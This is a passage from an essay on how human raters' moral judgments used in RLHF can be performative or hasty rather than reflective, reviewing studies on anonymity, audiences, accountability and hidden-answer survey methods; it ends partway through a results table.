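# Eliciting reflective rather than performative moral judgments from human raters

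## What performative moral judgments are and how a remedy could be tested

Companies that build AI systems such as chatbots pay or ask people, called raters, to judge what those systems write, and then use the judgments to train and test the systems. Many of these judgments are moral, such as whether a reply is harmful or whether someone in a short story acted wrongly. Developers usually want a reflective judgment, which the rater reaches after weighing the relevant considerations and would still stand by later. They may instead get a performative judgment, which the rater has shaped by how it will make them look to others or to themselves, or a snap judgment, which the rater gives before weighing the case.

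Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have worked on both problems for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Their remedies include anonymity, payment rules that reward honesty, enforced delay, instructions to reflect, changes in wording, guided interviews and group discussion. Far fewer studies have tested any of these remedies on people whose answers train an AI system.

### How a verdict becomes training data

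Suppose a supermarket employee is closing the store for the night. The day's unsold sandwiches are going in the bin, and company rules forbid staff to take them. A user asks a chatbot whether it would be all right for her to take two home, and the developer shows a rater two possible replies. Reply A says that this would be stealing. Reply B says that it is fine, since nobody loses anything. The rater picks the better reply.

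Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe what usually happens next, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer gathers many such comparisons and fits a reward model to them, which is a program that assigns each reply a single score $r$. In the most common version, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores have to reproduce the raters' choices through the formula

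$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before.

This last step can magnify small errors in the scores. Under ideal conditions, the trained chatbot gives a reply $y$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability before training, $r(y)$ is the reply's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose that A and B are the only possible replies, that they are equally likely before training, and that $\beta = 5$. If 45% of raters honestly prefer A, the trained chatbot will give A about 27% of the time. If another 15 raters in every hundred choose A because it sounds respectable,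 support for A rises to 60%, and the chatbot will give A about 88% of the time.

Hiring more raters does not fix this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that errors tend to cancel in a large dataset if they are independent and scatter around a stable preference, but a persistent bias in one direction remains after averaging, even when the raters never influence one another. The paper concerns raters under stress and offers a hypothesis with a plan for auditing it, so it should not be cited as a finding. The statistical point still applies to raters who share a wish to look decent.

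Some developers collect moral verdicts directly instead of comparisons. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a system called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations, most of them from educated, white Americans. On examples outside its training data, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the labels, so if some crowdworkers wrote down what they thought they ought to think, Delphi would score well by reproducing those answers too.

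Developers now have other sources of training signal, such as tasks with checkable answers and feedback from other AI models. Human preference data are still central in safety training, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They say RLHF makes three assumptions: that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling raters' answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. Most research has focused on the third. A performative judgment violates the second, because the rater has a view but reports something else. A snap judgment may violate the first, since the rater may not have a settled view yet.

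### Two faults that need different cures

Performative judgments and snap judgments are different faults, though they are easy to confuse because both contrast with "what people really think". A performative judgment can be slow and careful, and a snap judgment can be sincere. For example, four raters might all mark the employee's act as wrong.

Marta has thought about the sandwiches for five minutes and concluded that the employee may take them, because the food would otherwise go to waste. She marks the act as wrong anyway. The firm that sends her work can see her answers, and she doesn't want to look like someone who excuses theft.

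Joel answers sincerely, but in four seconds. He saw the words "company rules" and has not yet taken in that the food was going in the bin, and he would change his mind if he thought about it for a minute.

Priya also takes four seconds. She has no view about the sandwiches at all, and "wrong" is the respectable thing to click.

Tom thinks the case over and sincerely concludes that the act is wrong, because staff who are allowed to keep the leftovers have a reason to make too many sandwiches. He would tell anyone the same thing, and he would still say it next week.

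The developer receives four identical labels. Hiding the raters' identities may change Marta's label but will not change Joel's. Making everyone wait ten minutes may change Joel's, but Marta will probably use the time to write a better defense of an opinion she doesn't hold. Priya needs both remedies, because anonymity removes her reason for clicking "wrong" but doesn't give her a considered view. No remedy should change Tom's label. In an experiment, a technique that moved all four raters to "acceptable" would therefore show a large effect, even though it made Tom's label worse.

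### Why people misreport

Marta's answer shows a pattern that survey researchers call social desirability bias. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the systematic gap between a respondent's true attitude $y_i^*$ and the answer $y_i$ they give when they expect others to measure it against a norm $N_i$. The norm is the respondent's belief about what a typical member of their own group would say one *should* answer. Respondents weigh the downside of violating the norm against the discomfort of misreporting.

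Someone like Tom, whose own view matches the norm, has nothing to gain from misreporting, so a socially approved moral verdict doesn't prove that the rater is performing. A performative verdict can also be lenient. A rater whose friends are angry about food waste might privately think that rules should be followed and still click "acceptable".

Bursztyn and colleagues trace the bias to three motives, which call for different treatment.

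*Material costs.* The respondent fears a concrete loss, such as a legal penalty or a lost job, or hopes to stay on good terms with the people who run the study. For a rater, the loss might be rejected work or no further tasks. A promise of anonymity may not remove this fear, which can be rational. Bursztyn and colleagues cite 2013 work showing that worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for online piecework, looked anonymous but could reveal who the worker was. They also cite the finding that 87% of the US population can be identified from five-digit ZIP code, gender and date of birth, all of which surveys often collect.

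Respondents with *social image* concerns worry about what other people, including the researcher, will think of them, even if a bad opinion would have no concrete consequences. Marta could be sure of her pay and still not want a stranger to think she is soft on stealing.

Respondents may also be protecting their *self-image*: they want to keep thinking of themselves as a certain kind of person, even when they are certain that nobody else will ever see their answers. Privacy doesn't remove this motive, because respondents still know what they answered. For this case, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest asking about a third person, wording questions so that the less flattering answer is easier to admit, or paying for accuracy, although several of the methods in their review have a mixed record.

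Self-image also makes it harder to distinguish misreporting from believing. People protect a good opinion of themselves by attending to some considerations and forgetting others. If Marta had done that, she would have convinced herself that "wrong" was the right answer and reported it truthfully. Her verdict would still be performative, because she would have reached it to look good to herself.

### The reflective ideal and its critics

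The classic account of what a developer should want instead of answers like Marta's or Joel's comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to test ethical principles against people's judgments of particular cases, so he had to say whose judgments counted and under what conditions. His competent judges need normal intelligence, knowledge of the relevant facts, a willingness to reconsider, and the imagination to treat each of the competing interests as if it were their own. He deliberately did not require them to accept any particular principle, because using their verdicts to test principles would then have been circular.

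A verdict from such a person counts as a considered judgment if it meets seven conditions:

- The judge is immune from the reasonably foreseeable consequences of the verdict.
- The judge does not stand to gain personally from it.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably of an ordinary kind. Hypothetical cases are out.
- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
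- The judge feels certain of the verdict.
- The verdict is stable, in the sense that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases in the same way.
- The judge has not derived the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Marta's judgment fails the conditions on consequences and gain because she is protecting her reputation with her employer. Joel's fails the condition on careful inquiry. The final condition requires a judgment to be intuitive, which Rawls distinguished from impulsive. An intuitive judgment can follow a thorough inquiry, and even the use of a common-sense rule such as keeping one's promises.

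Very little of the human feedback used to train AI would meet Rawls's conditions. Raters depend on the people who receive their verdicts, and they mostly judge invented cases. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 proposal, and they did adopt his idea of looking for patterns in many people's verdicts on many cases. His conditions are much harder to meet. For example, crowdworkers who label written descriptions of situations have not heard the parties argue.

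Rawls later loosened the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgments in his 1971 version are those that people make when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach the right decision. People start from these judgments, compare them with general principles and the arguments for those principles, and revise the judgments or the principles until the two agree. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium.

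He kept the requirement of confidence, which some philosophers reject. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment is no reason to throw it out before reflection begins. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality. Filtering for confidence would keep the commitments and discard the pull. A developer who keeps only the verdicts raters feel sure of would run the same risk.

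A less demanding standard than Rawls's is enough for AI feedback. A reflective judgment must be one the rater would stand by, but other raters need not agree with it. Two people may both think hard about the sandwiches and still disagree.

A more basic objection is that reflection may only supply reasons for a verdict the person would have given anyway. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of their moral opinions, covering both broad principles and dilemmas then in the news. A trick in the survey's construction reversed some of the answers after people had given them. Participants often endorsed the reversed answers and argued for them coherently and unequivocally, moments after saying the opposite. Hall suggested to Medical Xpress (2012) that either many participants had no real attitudes on these topics, or ordinary survey scales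 fail to capture how complex the attitudes are.

Expertise does not seem to be a reliable defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced the effect. Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person who knows about such effects can correct for them. That is true, but it is a lot to ask of someone working through a queue of labels. I would not read the survey trick as proof that reflection is useless, because defending an answer on the spot is different from weighing a case before giving one. The trick does undermine the idea that a good argument is a sign of a considered view.

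### Standards for a verdict that has no record

A researcher who suspects people of lying about whether they voted can check the voter register. Bursztyn and colleagues insist on this kind of record for each individual, because averages cannot show whether admissions rose because guilty people owned up or because innocent people made mistakes. There is no such record for checking a moral judgment, such as whether the employee may take the sandwiches.

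Answer keys in moral tests for AI do not show whether the people who supplied the answers had thought about them. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of how social pressure changes AI models' answers, scores the models against labels from a dataset called ETHICS, which also supplied part of Delphi's training data. The study explicitly treats these labels as a working reference, not as objective moral truth. Researchers can use such labels to measure whether a model's answers have moved relative to the key.

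Studies of remedies therefore rely on substitutes, and each of them would let some of the four raters through.

The most direct substitute is endorsement on review, in which raters see their earlier verdict, perhaps with the arguments on both sides, and say whether they stand by it. Joel might well correct himself, but Marta would repeat her performance because the same firm is still watching. The participants in the survey trick would also have passed this test, by endorsing positions they had never taken.

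Stability over time is easier to measure, because the researcher only has to ask again. Ghafouri and colleagues trace the method to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers on several political issues. Such instability suggests that they had no attitude to measure. But stability is only limited evidence of reflection, since Marta will say "wrong" every time for the same reason. The test would also make a rater who changed her mind after a week of honest thought look unreliable.

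A researcher can also check whether a verdict stays the same when irrelevant features change, such as the order of the cases or wording that doesn't affect the facts. People choose differently when an option is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", for example, although the information is identical. A rater who mechanically applies "never break company rules" would do very well on this test without weighing anything. Two raters may also consistently apply different meanings of "wrong", one taking it as "against the rules" and the other as "blameworthy". The test has a further difficulty specific to moral judgments, because the researcher must answer a moral question to decide which features are irrelevant, such as whether it matters if the employee takes two sandwiches or twenty.

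Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency checks like these to sort responses into four types: answers with no attitude behind them, preferences made up on the spot, answers caused by faults in the measuring instrument, and genuine preferences. Performance has no separate type, so if a rater consistently reported the approved verdict, whatever the wording, those answers would be classified as genuine preferences.

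Raters' conduct is an unreliable test of whether their moral judgments are sincere. Suppose Marta labels taking leftover food against the rules as wrong, then takes a sandwich herself. Her conduct casts doubt on her label, but she may have meant it. Hunger or the example of others regularly leads people to do things they sincerely believe are wrong. People also behave better when someone is watching, so conduct can be a performance too. And for many of the questions that developers ask raters, there is no conduct to observe.

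The remaining measure, the gap between public and private answers, is the closest to the idea of performance. It compares raters who answer under their own names with raters who answer anonymously. Joel and Tom would correctly show no gap, since neither is performing, but this means the measure would not detect Joel's haste. It also understates the problem when people want to protect their self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues note that private answers may still lie well above the least that people would claim if they had no image to protect. Nor does a gap show which answer is better. Someone who expects to defend a verdict in front of others may change it to seem respectable, or may think about it properly for the first time.

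## Experiments that vary who can see the verdict

Psychologists and economists have measured the gap between public and private answers by asking participants to imagine an audience or by putting them in front of a real one. In one large set of experiments, nobody was watching, and the researchers looked for signs that people performed anyway. The participants were mostly students and online workers, and none were labeling chatbot replies, so the results apply to paid raters only by analogy.

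### What people expect others to infer

A rater can perform only if she knows what impression a verdict will make. Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, tested this knowledge with dilemmas in which causing harm would lead to the better overall outcome. In one, soldiers are hunting for townspeople in hiding, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby whose noise would give everyone away. Rom's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, reports the same seven studies in full.

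Study 1 recruited 200 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Some read that a student called Brad had either accepted or rejected smothering the baby, then rated his warmth and competence on seven-point scales. Brad scored 5.00 for warmth when he rejected the harm and 4.03 when he accepted it. Other participants gave their own verdict and predicted how an observer would rate them. They also expected to seem warmer if they had rejected the harm (5.16) than if they had accepted it (3.36). A third group gave a verdict and rated themselves, and their ratings of their own warmth did not differ significantly by verdict.

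In Study 2, some of the 373 participants had to imagine that an observer was misinformed about their verdict. Those who had rejected the harm now expected to look cold (2.94), and those who had accepted it expected to look warmer (4.42). Their predictions matched the verdict the observer believed they had given, rather than their actual one.

Expectations about competence were weaker. Participants thought that accepting the harm would make them look more competent, but the difference was statistically significant only in Study 3, with 131 German students. People seem to know quite well that their verdict can make them look less warm, but to be less sure that it can make them look more competent.

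### Verdicts follow the trait that a setting prizes

Rom and Conway then varied which trait would make a good impression.

In Study 4, 120 participants in Germany judged three dilemmas. One sentence in the instructions told half of them that the study measured logical reasoning and the other half that it measured emotional competency.

The 200 Americans in Study 5 imagined interviewing for a job as a military physician. The job description emphasized either ambition and independence or sensitivity and listening. The interviewer presented a dilemma about whether to withhold care from one patient so that the patient's organs could save five others.

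Study 6 had 200 Americans imagine another interview, this time for a scholarship they badly wanted. The foundation was looking for either skilled, ambitious thinkers or good-natured, helpful listeners. Participants read a dilemma about a vaccine and gave three answers: what they thought the interviewers expected, what they would say privately, and what they would say in front of the interviewers.

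The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 (harm is not acceptable) to 7 (harm is acceptable).

| Study and answer | Setting prizes warmth | Setting prizes competence |
|---|---|---|
| Study 4, verdict given | 4.06 | 4.74 |
| Study 5, verdict the interviewer was thought to want | 3.00 | 3.84 |
| Study 5, verdict given | 3.21 | 4.36 |
| Study 6, verdict the interviewers were thought to want | 4.60 | 5.64 |
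| Study 6, public verdict | 4.37 | 5.40 |
| Study 6, private verdict | 5.28 | 5.16 |

Participants' verdicts shifted by a similar amount each time, a little under half a standard deviation. (For Study 4 the dissertation reports an effect size of 1.70, but its means and standard deviations give 0.46.) The shift in Study 4 is the most worrying for anyone who writes instructions for raters, because one sentence about the study's purpose was enough to produce it.

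In their abstract, Rom and Conway report that public but not private verdicts shifted in Studies 4 to 6, but only Study 6 asked for a private verdict. In Studies 4 and 5, the wording may have changed what people really thought. Someone who has just read about logical reasoning may weigh the numbers more heavily and sincerely reach a different conclusion. Rom acknowledges this possibility and designed Study 6 to rule it out.

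Study 6 supports the idea of performance, since the setting moved the public verdicts by about a point and left the private ones almost unchanged. But the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The interview was imaginary, so the study shows that people can say how they would adjust a verdict for an audience but doesn't show them adjusting one. The same person gave the expected, private and public answers one after another, which encourages people to make them differ, and the "private" answer also went to the researchers. With 100 people in each group, the reported figures are also consistent with a private shift of up to half a point in the same direction, about half the size of the public one.

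The direction of the shift depended on which trait the foundation valued. Participants condemned the harmful act more in public than in private, by almost a full point, when the foundation valued warmth, but excused it more in public, by about a quarter of a point, when it valued competence. Rom reports no separate test of these two gaps, and the smaller one could easily be noise. Still, a developer who assumed that raters always condemn too much when they perform, and corrected every label toward leniency, could increase the bias on a project where raters wanted to seem hard-headed.

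In some of the earlier experiments that Rom reviews, other people were actually present. In 2012, Kundu and Cummins had confederates answer moral dilemmas before the participant did, and participants moved toward the confederates' answers. Bostyn and Roets ran a similar study in 2016 and argued that people conform more toward rejecting harm than toward accepting it. By contrast, Lucas and Livingstone found in 2014 that people became more willing to accept harm after making a social connection with others. Rom suggests that these participants had already shown their warmth and felt free to show other qualities.

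### Punishment in front of an audience

In economic games, participants pay real money to punish a wrongdoer, which gives the audience something more tangible to observe. *Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) varied who would learn how much each person had paid.

Their second experiment began with a game between two players. If both had cooperated, each would have received $25. One player cooperated, but the other took advantage of this and defected, so the cooperator received $0 and the defector received $30. The researchers then showed this outcome to 87 students who had not played the game and gave each student $10. Each dollar a student gave up would take three dollars from the defector. The instructions called this a "deduction" and avoided the word "punishment".

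In the anonymous condition, students sealed their money in envelopes and dropped the deduction into a closed bin as they left, so nobody could find out what any one student had done. In another condition, each student counted out the deduction in front of an experimenter. In the most public condition, students expected to stand up and announce their decision to everyone in the session.

| Who would know | Students who punished | Average spent |
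|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 |
| The experimenters and about 15 other students | 67% | $3.17 |

Students spent significantly more in both observed conditions than in the anonymous one. The two observed conditions did not differ significantly, so one observer may have most of the effect of a roomful. An earlier experiment with 43 students found a difference in the same direction but was less conclusive, with 38% punishing anonymously and 47% in front of an experimenter.

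When the students explained their decisions in writing, none mentioned being observed, so asking people about their motives would have missed the effect. At least one student in the most public condition announced a false outcome to the room, which suggests that some students cared a good deal about how they looked.

The anonymous figure is not a reliable measure of the students' moral opinions, because a student could sincerely think the defector deserved to lose $30 and still prefer to keep the $10 it would cost to punish him. One student in the anonymous condition wrote that there was "no reason not to take as much money as I could". An audience may have shamed some students into acting on a judgment they really held. Calling an act wrong costs raters no money, so the experiment is better evidence that people respond to an observer than that public verdicts are insincere.

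More recent work separates the desire to punish from the belief that punishment is right. *Punitive but discerning* (2025) reports eight studies of political controversies with 15,472 Americans. In some of these studies, liberals decided whether to punish alleged sexual harassment and conservatives decided whether to punish alleged discrimination against men. Both groups punished more often in public than in private, even when people judged the punishment morally questionable. Reputation had a similar effect when the punishment was clearly deserved, so people still distinguished between the two kinds of case. If raters behave the same way, an audience will make their labels more severe overall but leave much of their ranking of acts by wrongness unchanged.

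An audience can also restrain people. *Brutality Under Cover of Ambiguity* (2015) examines punitive attitudes that people express only when they can plausibly deny having them, and reports that even minimal accountability easily switched this punitiveness off. Together with the scholarship study, this suggests asking what a particular audience approves of before predicting how it will influence people's judgments.

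### Outrage when nobody is watching

Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that anonymity does not eliminate performative judgments, even if people perform only for others, because people are so used to being observed that they act by default as if their reputation were at stake.

The researchers wanted to know what happens when people are anonymous, so instead of comparing anonymous people with observed ones, they varied how useful condemnation would have been if someone had been watching. They reasoned that condemning selfishness is one way to show that you can be trusted, but sharing your own money is a better one. People who have had a chance to share therefore gain less by condemning others. If these people also express less outrage when nobody can see them, concern for reputation is probably still affecting them.

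In the basic game, one Mechanical Turk worker received 30 cents and could give half to a stranger. Other workers rated how outraged they were at someone who had kept everything. These raters all judged the same selfish act, but only some of them also had a chance to share money with a different stranger.

Over seven experiments with 8,440 workers, those with no chance to share reported outrage of 35.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30.2 for those with a chance to share. Four experiments with real penalties gave a similar result. When workers could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from the selfish person, 32% of those with no chance to share paid, compared with 27% of the others. In comparable experiments where a later player could see the choice and decide how much money to entrust to the worker, 39% of those with no chance to share paid, compared with 30% of the others.

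Workers who kept their own money may instead have felt awkward about condemning someone else for doing the same. To check this, Jordan and Rand invited workers from one experiment back about two weeks later and gave all of them a chance to share. Among those who shared this time, an earlier chance to share had still reduced outrage. The reduction was larger among those who kept their money, so discomfort with hypocrisy or sympathy for someone who made the same choice probably explains part of the result.

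The workers may not have believed they were anonymous. In the seventh experiment, 83% correctly said that no other player could affect their pay, and the effect remained when only their data were analyzed. But that question did not cover the people running the study. Worker IDs can be traceable, so a cautious worker had some reason to behave as if someone might look.

The effect is also small, about a sixth of a standard deviation for outrage. It shows that people still have some concern for their reputation when they are anonymous, but not how much anonymity reduces that concern.

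Concern for self-image may explain some of what remains. After one experiment, Jordan and Rand asked 2,924 workers how much they had cared about whether their decisions would make them look good to themselves and to others. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.38 for themselves and 2.87 for others. Jordan and Rand cannot tell whether workers with no chance to share felt angrier or only reported more anger. If they did feel angrier, their answers were sincere, and a promise of privacy would not have changed them.

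Jordan and Rand measured workers' carefulness by how well they understood the rules and how they did on short math problems with tempting wrong answers. When punishment cost money, only the less careful workers responded significantly to the chance to share. When workers rated their outrage, which was free, careful workers responded about as much as the others. Labeling an act as wrong is also free, so recruiting careful raters may not be enough to remove this effect.

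### What anonymity costs

Anonymity can also make answers worse. Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and co-authors published three studies in 2012 in which college students answered questions about themselves, some with complete anonymity. Anonymous students sometimes admitted to more undesirable traits, which researchers had often taken as a sign of greater honesty. But their answers were less accurate, and they did more satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer to save effort. Lelkes and co-authors propose that people who can't be held to account have less reason to lie but also less reason to take care.

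Careless answers can be mistaken for candor. Suppose 10% of people hold an unpopular view and everyone who reads the question answers truthfully. If a fifth of respondents stop reading and click "yes" or "no" at random, the share of answers expressing the unpopular view rises from 10% to 18% (a tenth of the careful 80%, plus half of the careless 20%), even though nobody has become more honest.

The same thing could happen with the supermarket sandwiches. Suppose a developer makes its raters anonymous and the share who call the employee's act acceptable rises from 20% to 30%. Some of the new answers may come from people like Marta, who always thought it acceptable and now feel free to say so, and others from people like Priya, who used to click "wrong" because it was respectable and now click anything. The developer cannot tell from the totals how many came from each. Survey researchers have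 tried other ways of protecting respondents, such as list experiments and randomized response, which hide an individual's answer within a group total or behind a chance event.

A developer could choose a middle option between full exposure and complete anonymity by hiding raters' names from the client but giving each rater a permanent code. Someone could then notice if a rater answers every case in four seconds. Lelkes and co-authors' results concern complete anonymity, whereas the code would preserve some accountability. It would also still give Marta some reason to perform, particularly if she suspects that the client can link the code to her.

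### When an audience improves thinking

The opposite approach is to hold people accountable for their judgments. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that the effect of expecting to justify a judgment varies, depending in large part on what people know about the audience and when they learn that it exists.

People who know what the audience thinks tend to move toward its opinion, which saves them the effort of working out their own. People who learn about the audience only after committing to a judgment tend to look for arguments that support it. They are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn in advance that they must justify themselves to someone whose views they don't know and who is well informed, wants an accurate answer, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Because they can't guess the approved answer, they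 have to anticipate objections from several sides. It also helps if the audience wants to know how they reached the judgment and does not just reward or punish the result.

This could help Joel, who judged the sandwich case too quickly. If he knew that someone would ask for his reasons, he might read the case again. The support for this is indirect. In much of the research that Lerner and Tetlock review, better thinking meant avoiding a recognized error, and moral verdicts have no comparable standard. Accountability can even make some errors worse. People who expect to justify themselves may give weight to irrelevant details to show that they have considered everything.

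Moral disputes provide more direct evidence. Jordan and Kteily (2023), in *How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking*, asked people whether they would sign petitions calling for punishment over politically charged issues. Before deciding, each person could read articles opposing the petition. The researchers varied what an evaluator from the same political side would see: nothing, only whether the person signed, or both whether they signed and whether they read the opposing articles first.

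Concern for reputation encouraged people to sign, including some who had not read the opposing case. But evaluators preferred people who read the articles before signing to those who signed without reading. When evaluators could also see whether people had read the articles, more people read them, and the number who signed without reading stayed about the same or fell. Jordan and Kteily conclude that drawing attention to how people decide may encourage reflection.

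A comparable change for raters would be to let the client see whether each rater had opened the arguments on both sides, but not which verdict the rater gave. However, people can perform reflection too, and a rater can open an article without reading it. Written reasons have the same problem, because raters can choose them for the impression they make. In the last of Rom and Conway's studies, 401 Americans rated Brad after reading his verdict and a short explanation. Whichever verdict he gave, he scored higher for warmth when he explained himself emotionally (5.05, against 4.78 for a logical explanation) and higher for competence when he explained himself logically (5.01, against 4.74 for an emotional one).

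### The client as audience

Paid raters have an audience even when they work alone at home, because the client reads their answers and may be able to reject the work or stop sending more. Kurzban and colleagues' results suggest that even one such observer could change what people do.

Jordan and Rand's 2,924 workers, who rated how much they cared about looking good to themselves and to others, also rated how much they cared about looking good to the "HIT requestor", Mechanical Turk's name for whoever posts a task and pays for it. The average was 2.74 out of 7, slightly lower than for other people in general. Their concern was modest, but these workers had little to fear, because they were playing a short game with researchers who could not link their answers to their identities. A rater who depends on one client for next month's income is more like the applicants in Rom and Conway's imagined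 interviews, who wanted something from the people asking the question.

The client is also a poor audience by Lerner and Tetlock's standards, because raters can often work out what it thinks. Guidelines and worked examples reveal its views, as do the test questions with fixed answers that are commonly mixed in, at least if raters find out which ones they got wrong. Raters learn to be accurate from this feedback when the question is whether a picture contains a bicycle, but in the sandwich case they learn the client's moral opinion and are penalized for disagreeing. Marta's safest course is then to predict the client's answer. Tom, who sincerely believes the act is wrong, would have to do the same if that answer were "acceptable".

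A developer could measure how much concerns about pay and the client's opinion affect verdicts by randomly assigning raters to three groups that judge the same cases. The first group would work under the usual rules, giving answers under their names that could be rejected. The second would also give named answers but have guaranteed payment, so comparing it with the first would show the effect of fear of losing pay. The third would have guaranteed payment and use codes that the client could not trace, so comparing it with the second would show the effect of wanting to look good to the client. Half of each group could be told that the client valued compassion, and the other half that it valued clear thinking. If the two halves' verdicts diverged under the usual rules but converged when the client could not trace them, that would show that raters were performing for the client.

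The developer would also need to measure separately how carefully raters read, for example by asking about the facts of each case, such as whether the sandwiches were going in the bin. Otherwise, the developer could mistake a group that had stopped reading for one that had started to answer freely.

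## Surveys checked against known facts

If more raters call the sandwich case "acceptable", a developer cannot tell from the totals whether the raters have become more honest or more careless. Survey researchers sometimes can, because they often ask about conduct that leaves a record, such as paying tax or voting. They have used such records to test two methods that hide each person's answer even from the researcher.

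### Hiding a single answer

In a list experiment, respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. A developer could show half its raters three statements about other cases, such as "A cyclist may ride through a red light on an empty road". The other half would see the same three plus "The employee may take the sandwiches". If the first half agree with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 1.8, the developer estimates that 30% of raters think the employee may take the sandwiches. A rater who answers "two" doesn't reveal their view of the sandwiches, although one who answers "four" does. The estimate is sound only if raters count truthfully and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the other three.

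In the version of randomized response that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, a chance device picks which of two statements the respondent answers. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* illustrates the method with attitudes to capital punishment, so it can be used to ask about attitudes as well as conduct.

In a simpler version, each rater tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she says truthfully whether the employee's act was wrong or acceptable. If it lands tails, she says "acceptable" whatever she thinks. Suppose 35 of 100 raters say "wrong". About 50 should have tossed heads, and only they could say "wrong", so the estimated share of raters who think the act was wrong is 35/50, or 70%.

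The individual labels are much less informative than the total. If the estimate is right, about 35 of the 65 raters who said "acceptable" think the act was wrong and were following the coin. If everyone obeyed the coin, the "wrong" labels would all be sincere, but the developer can't see the coin. Marta, who privately finds the act acceptable, can click "wrong" on heads or tails, and her label will look the same as Tom's sincere one.

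The coin also makes the estimate less precise. If $\lambda$ is the share who say "wrong" and $n$ is the number of raters, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{(1/2)^2\,n} = \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{0.25\,n} = \frac{0.91}{n}$$

With a direct question and honest raters, the variance would be $0.7 \times 0.3 / n = 0.21/n$. The coin method therefore needs about 430 raters to match the precision of 100 direct answers. List experiments can need even more. If each of the three other statements splits raters evenly and independently, the example above needs about sixteen times as many raters as a direct question. When only three raters judge a case, the coin method can only give an estimate of 0%, 67%, 133% or 200%.

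Raters who ignore the instructions distort the result more under the coin method than under a direct question. Suppose ten of the 100 raters always click "wrong" to look respectable, while the other ninety follow the instructions and 70% of them think the act was wrong. A direct question would give 73% on average, while the coin method would give 83% because it counts each of the ten twice.

### Why more admissions may not mean more honesty

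Most tests of these methods have no records to check answers against. Instead, researchers ask some people directly and others by a hidden method, then assume that the method with the higher rate of admission gets more honest answers. By that standard, the hidden methods do well. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a 2005 meta-analysis in which randomized response raised reports of stigmatized behavior by an average of 11 percentage points, and other meta-analyses in which list experiments also produced higher rates than direct questions.

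But innocent people who misunderstand the instructions can also raise the rate, which is why Bursztyn and colleagues insist on a record of what each respondent did. Studies with such records can measure two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of people who did something that the method counts as not having done it. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not do it that the method counts as having done it.

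Researchers can't check individual answers when a survey method, such as a list experiment, hides them. Instead, they use records to divide respondents into groups and apply the method to each group separately. If a list experiment estimates that 16% of tax-compliant firms evaded tax, the whole 16% is error.

### Taxes, votes and dice

In *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) surveyed 3,383 businesses in Uganda and linked their answers to the records of two tax authorities. In *The Misreporting Trade-off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, Kuhn and Vivyan (2022) checked answers about voting in Britain and New Zealand against whether respondents had actually voted.

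To check survey answers against actual behavior, Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, gave 6,505 Mechanical Turk workers a chance to cheat for a $2 bonus. In one game, workers privately predicted the roll of a die and then reported whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but they could calculate how many workers had cheated because only a sixth should have won by luck. In the other game, workers had to roll a six on a digital die, and the researchers could see the result. Afterwards, they asked the workers whether they had reported honestly.

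Bursztyn and colleagues compiled the results in the table. The crosswise method in the dice rows is a form of randomized response. People consider a sensitive question and a harmless one, such as whether a parent's birthday falls in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same.

| Conduct and method | True rate | Estimate | False negatives | False positives | Correct overall |
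|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion, direct question | 43% | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| Tax evasion, list experiment | 43% | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Tax evasion, randomized response | 43% | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |
| Not voting in Britain, direct question | 13% | 10% | 27% | 2% | 95% |
| Not voting in Britain, list experiment | 13% | 14% | 43% | 8% | 87% |
| Cheating on the prediction, direct question | 24% | 2% | 90% | 0% | 79% |
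| Cheating on the prediction, crosswise | 27% | 15% | 72% | 11% | 73% |
| Cheating on the six, direct question | 4% | 4% | 29% | 1% | 98% |
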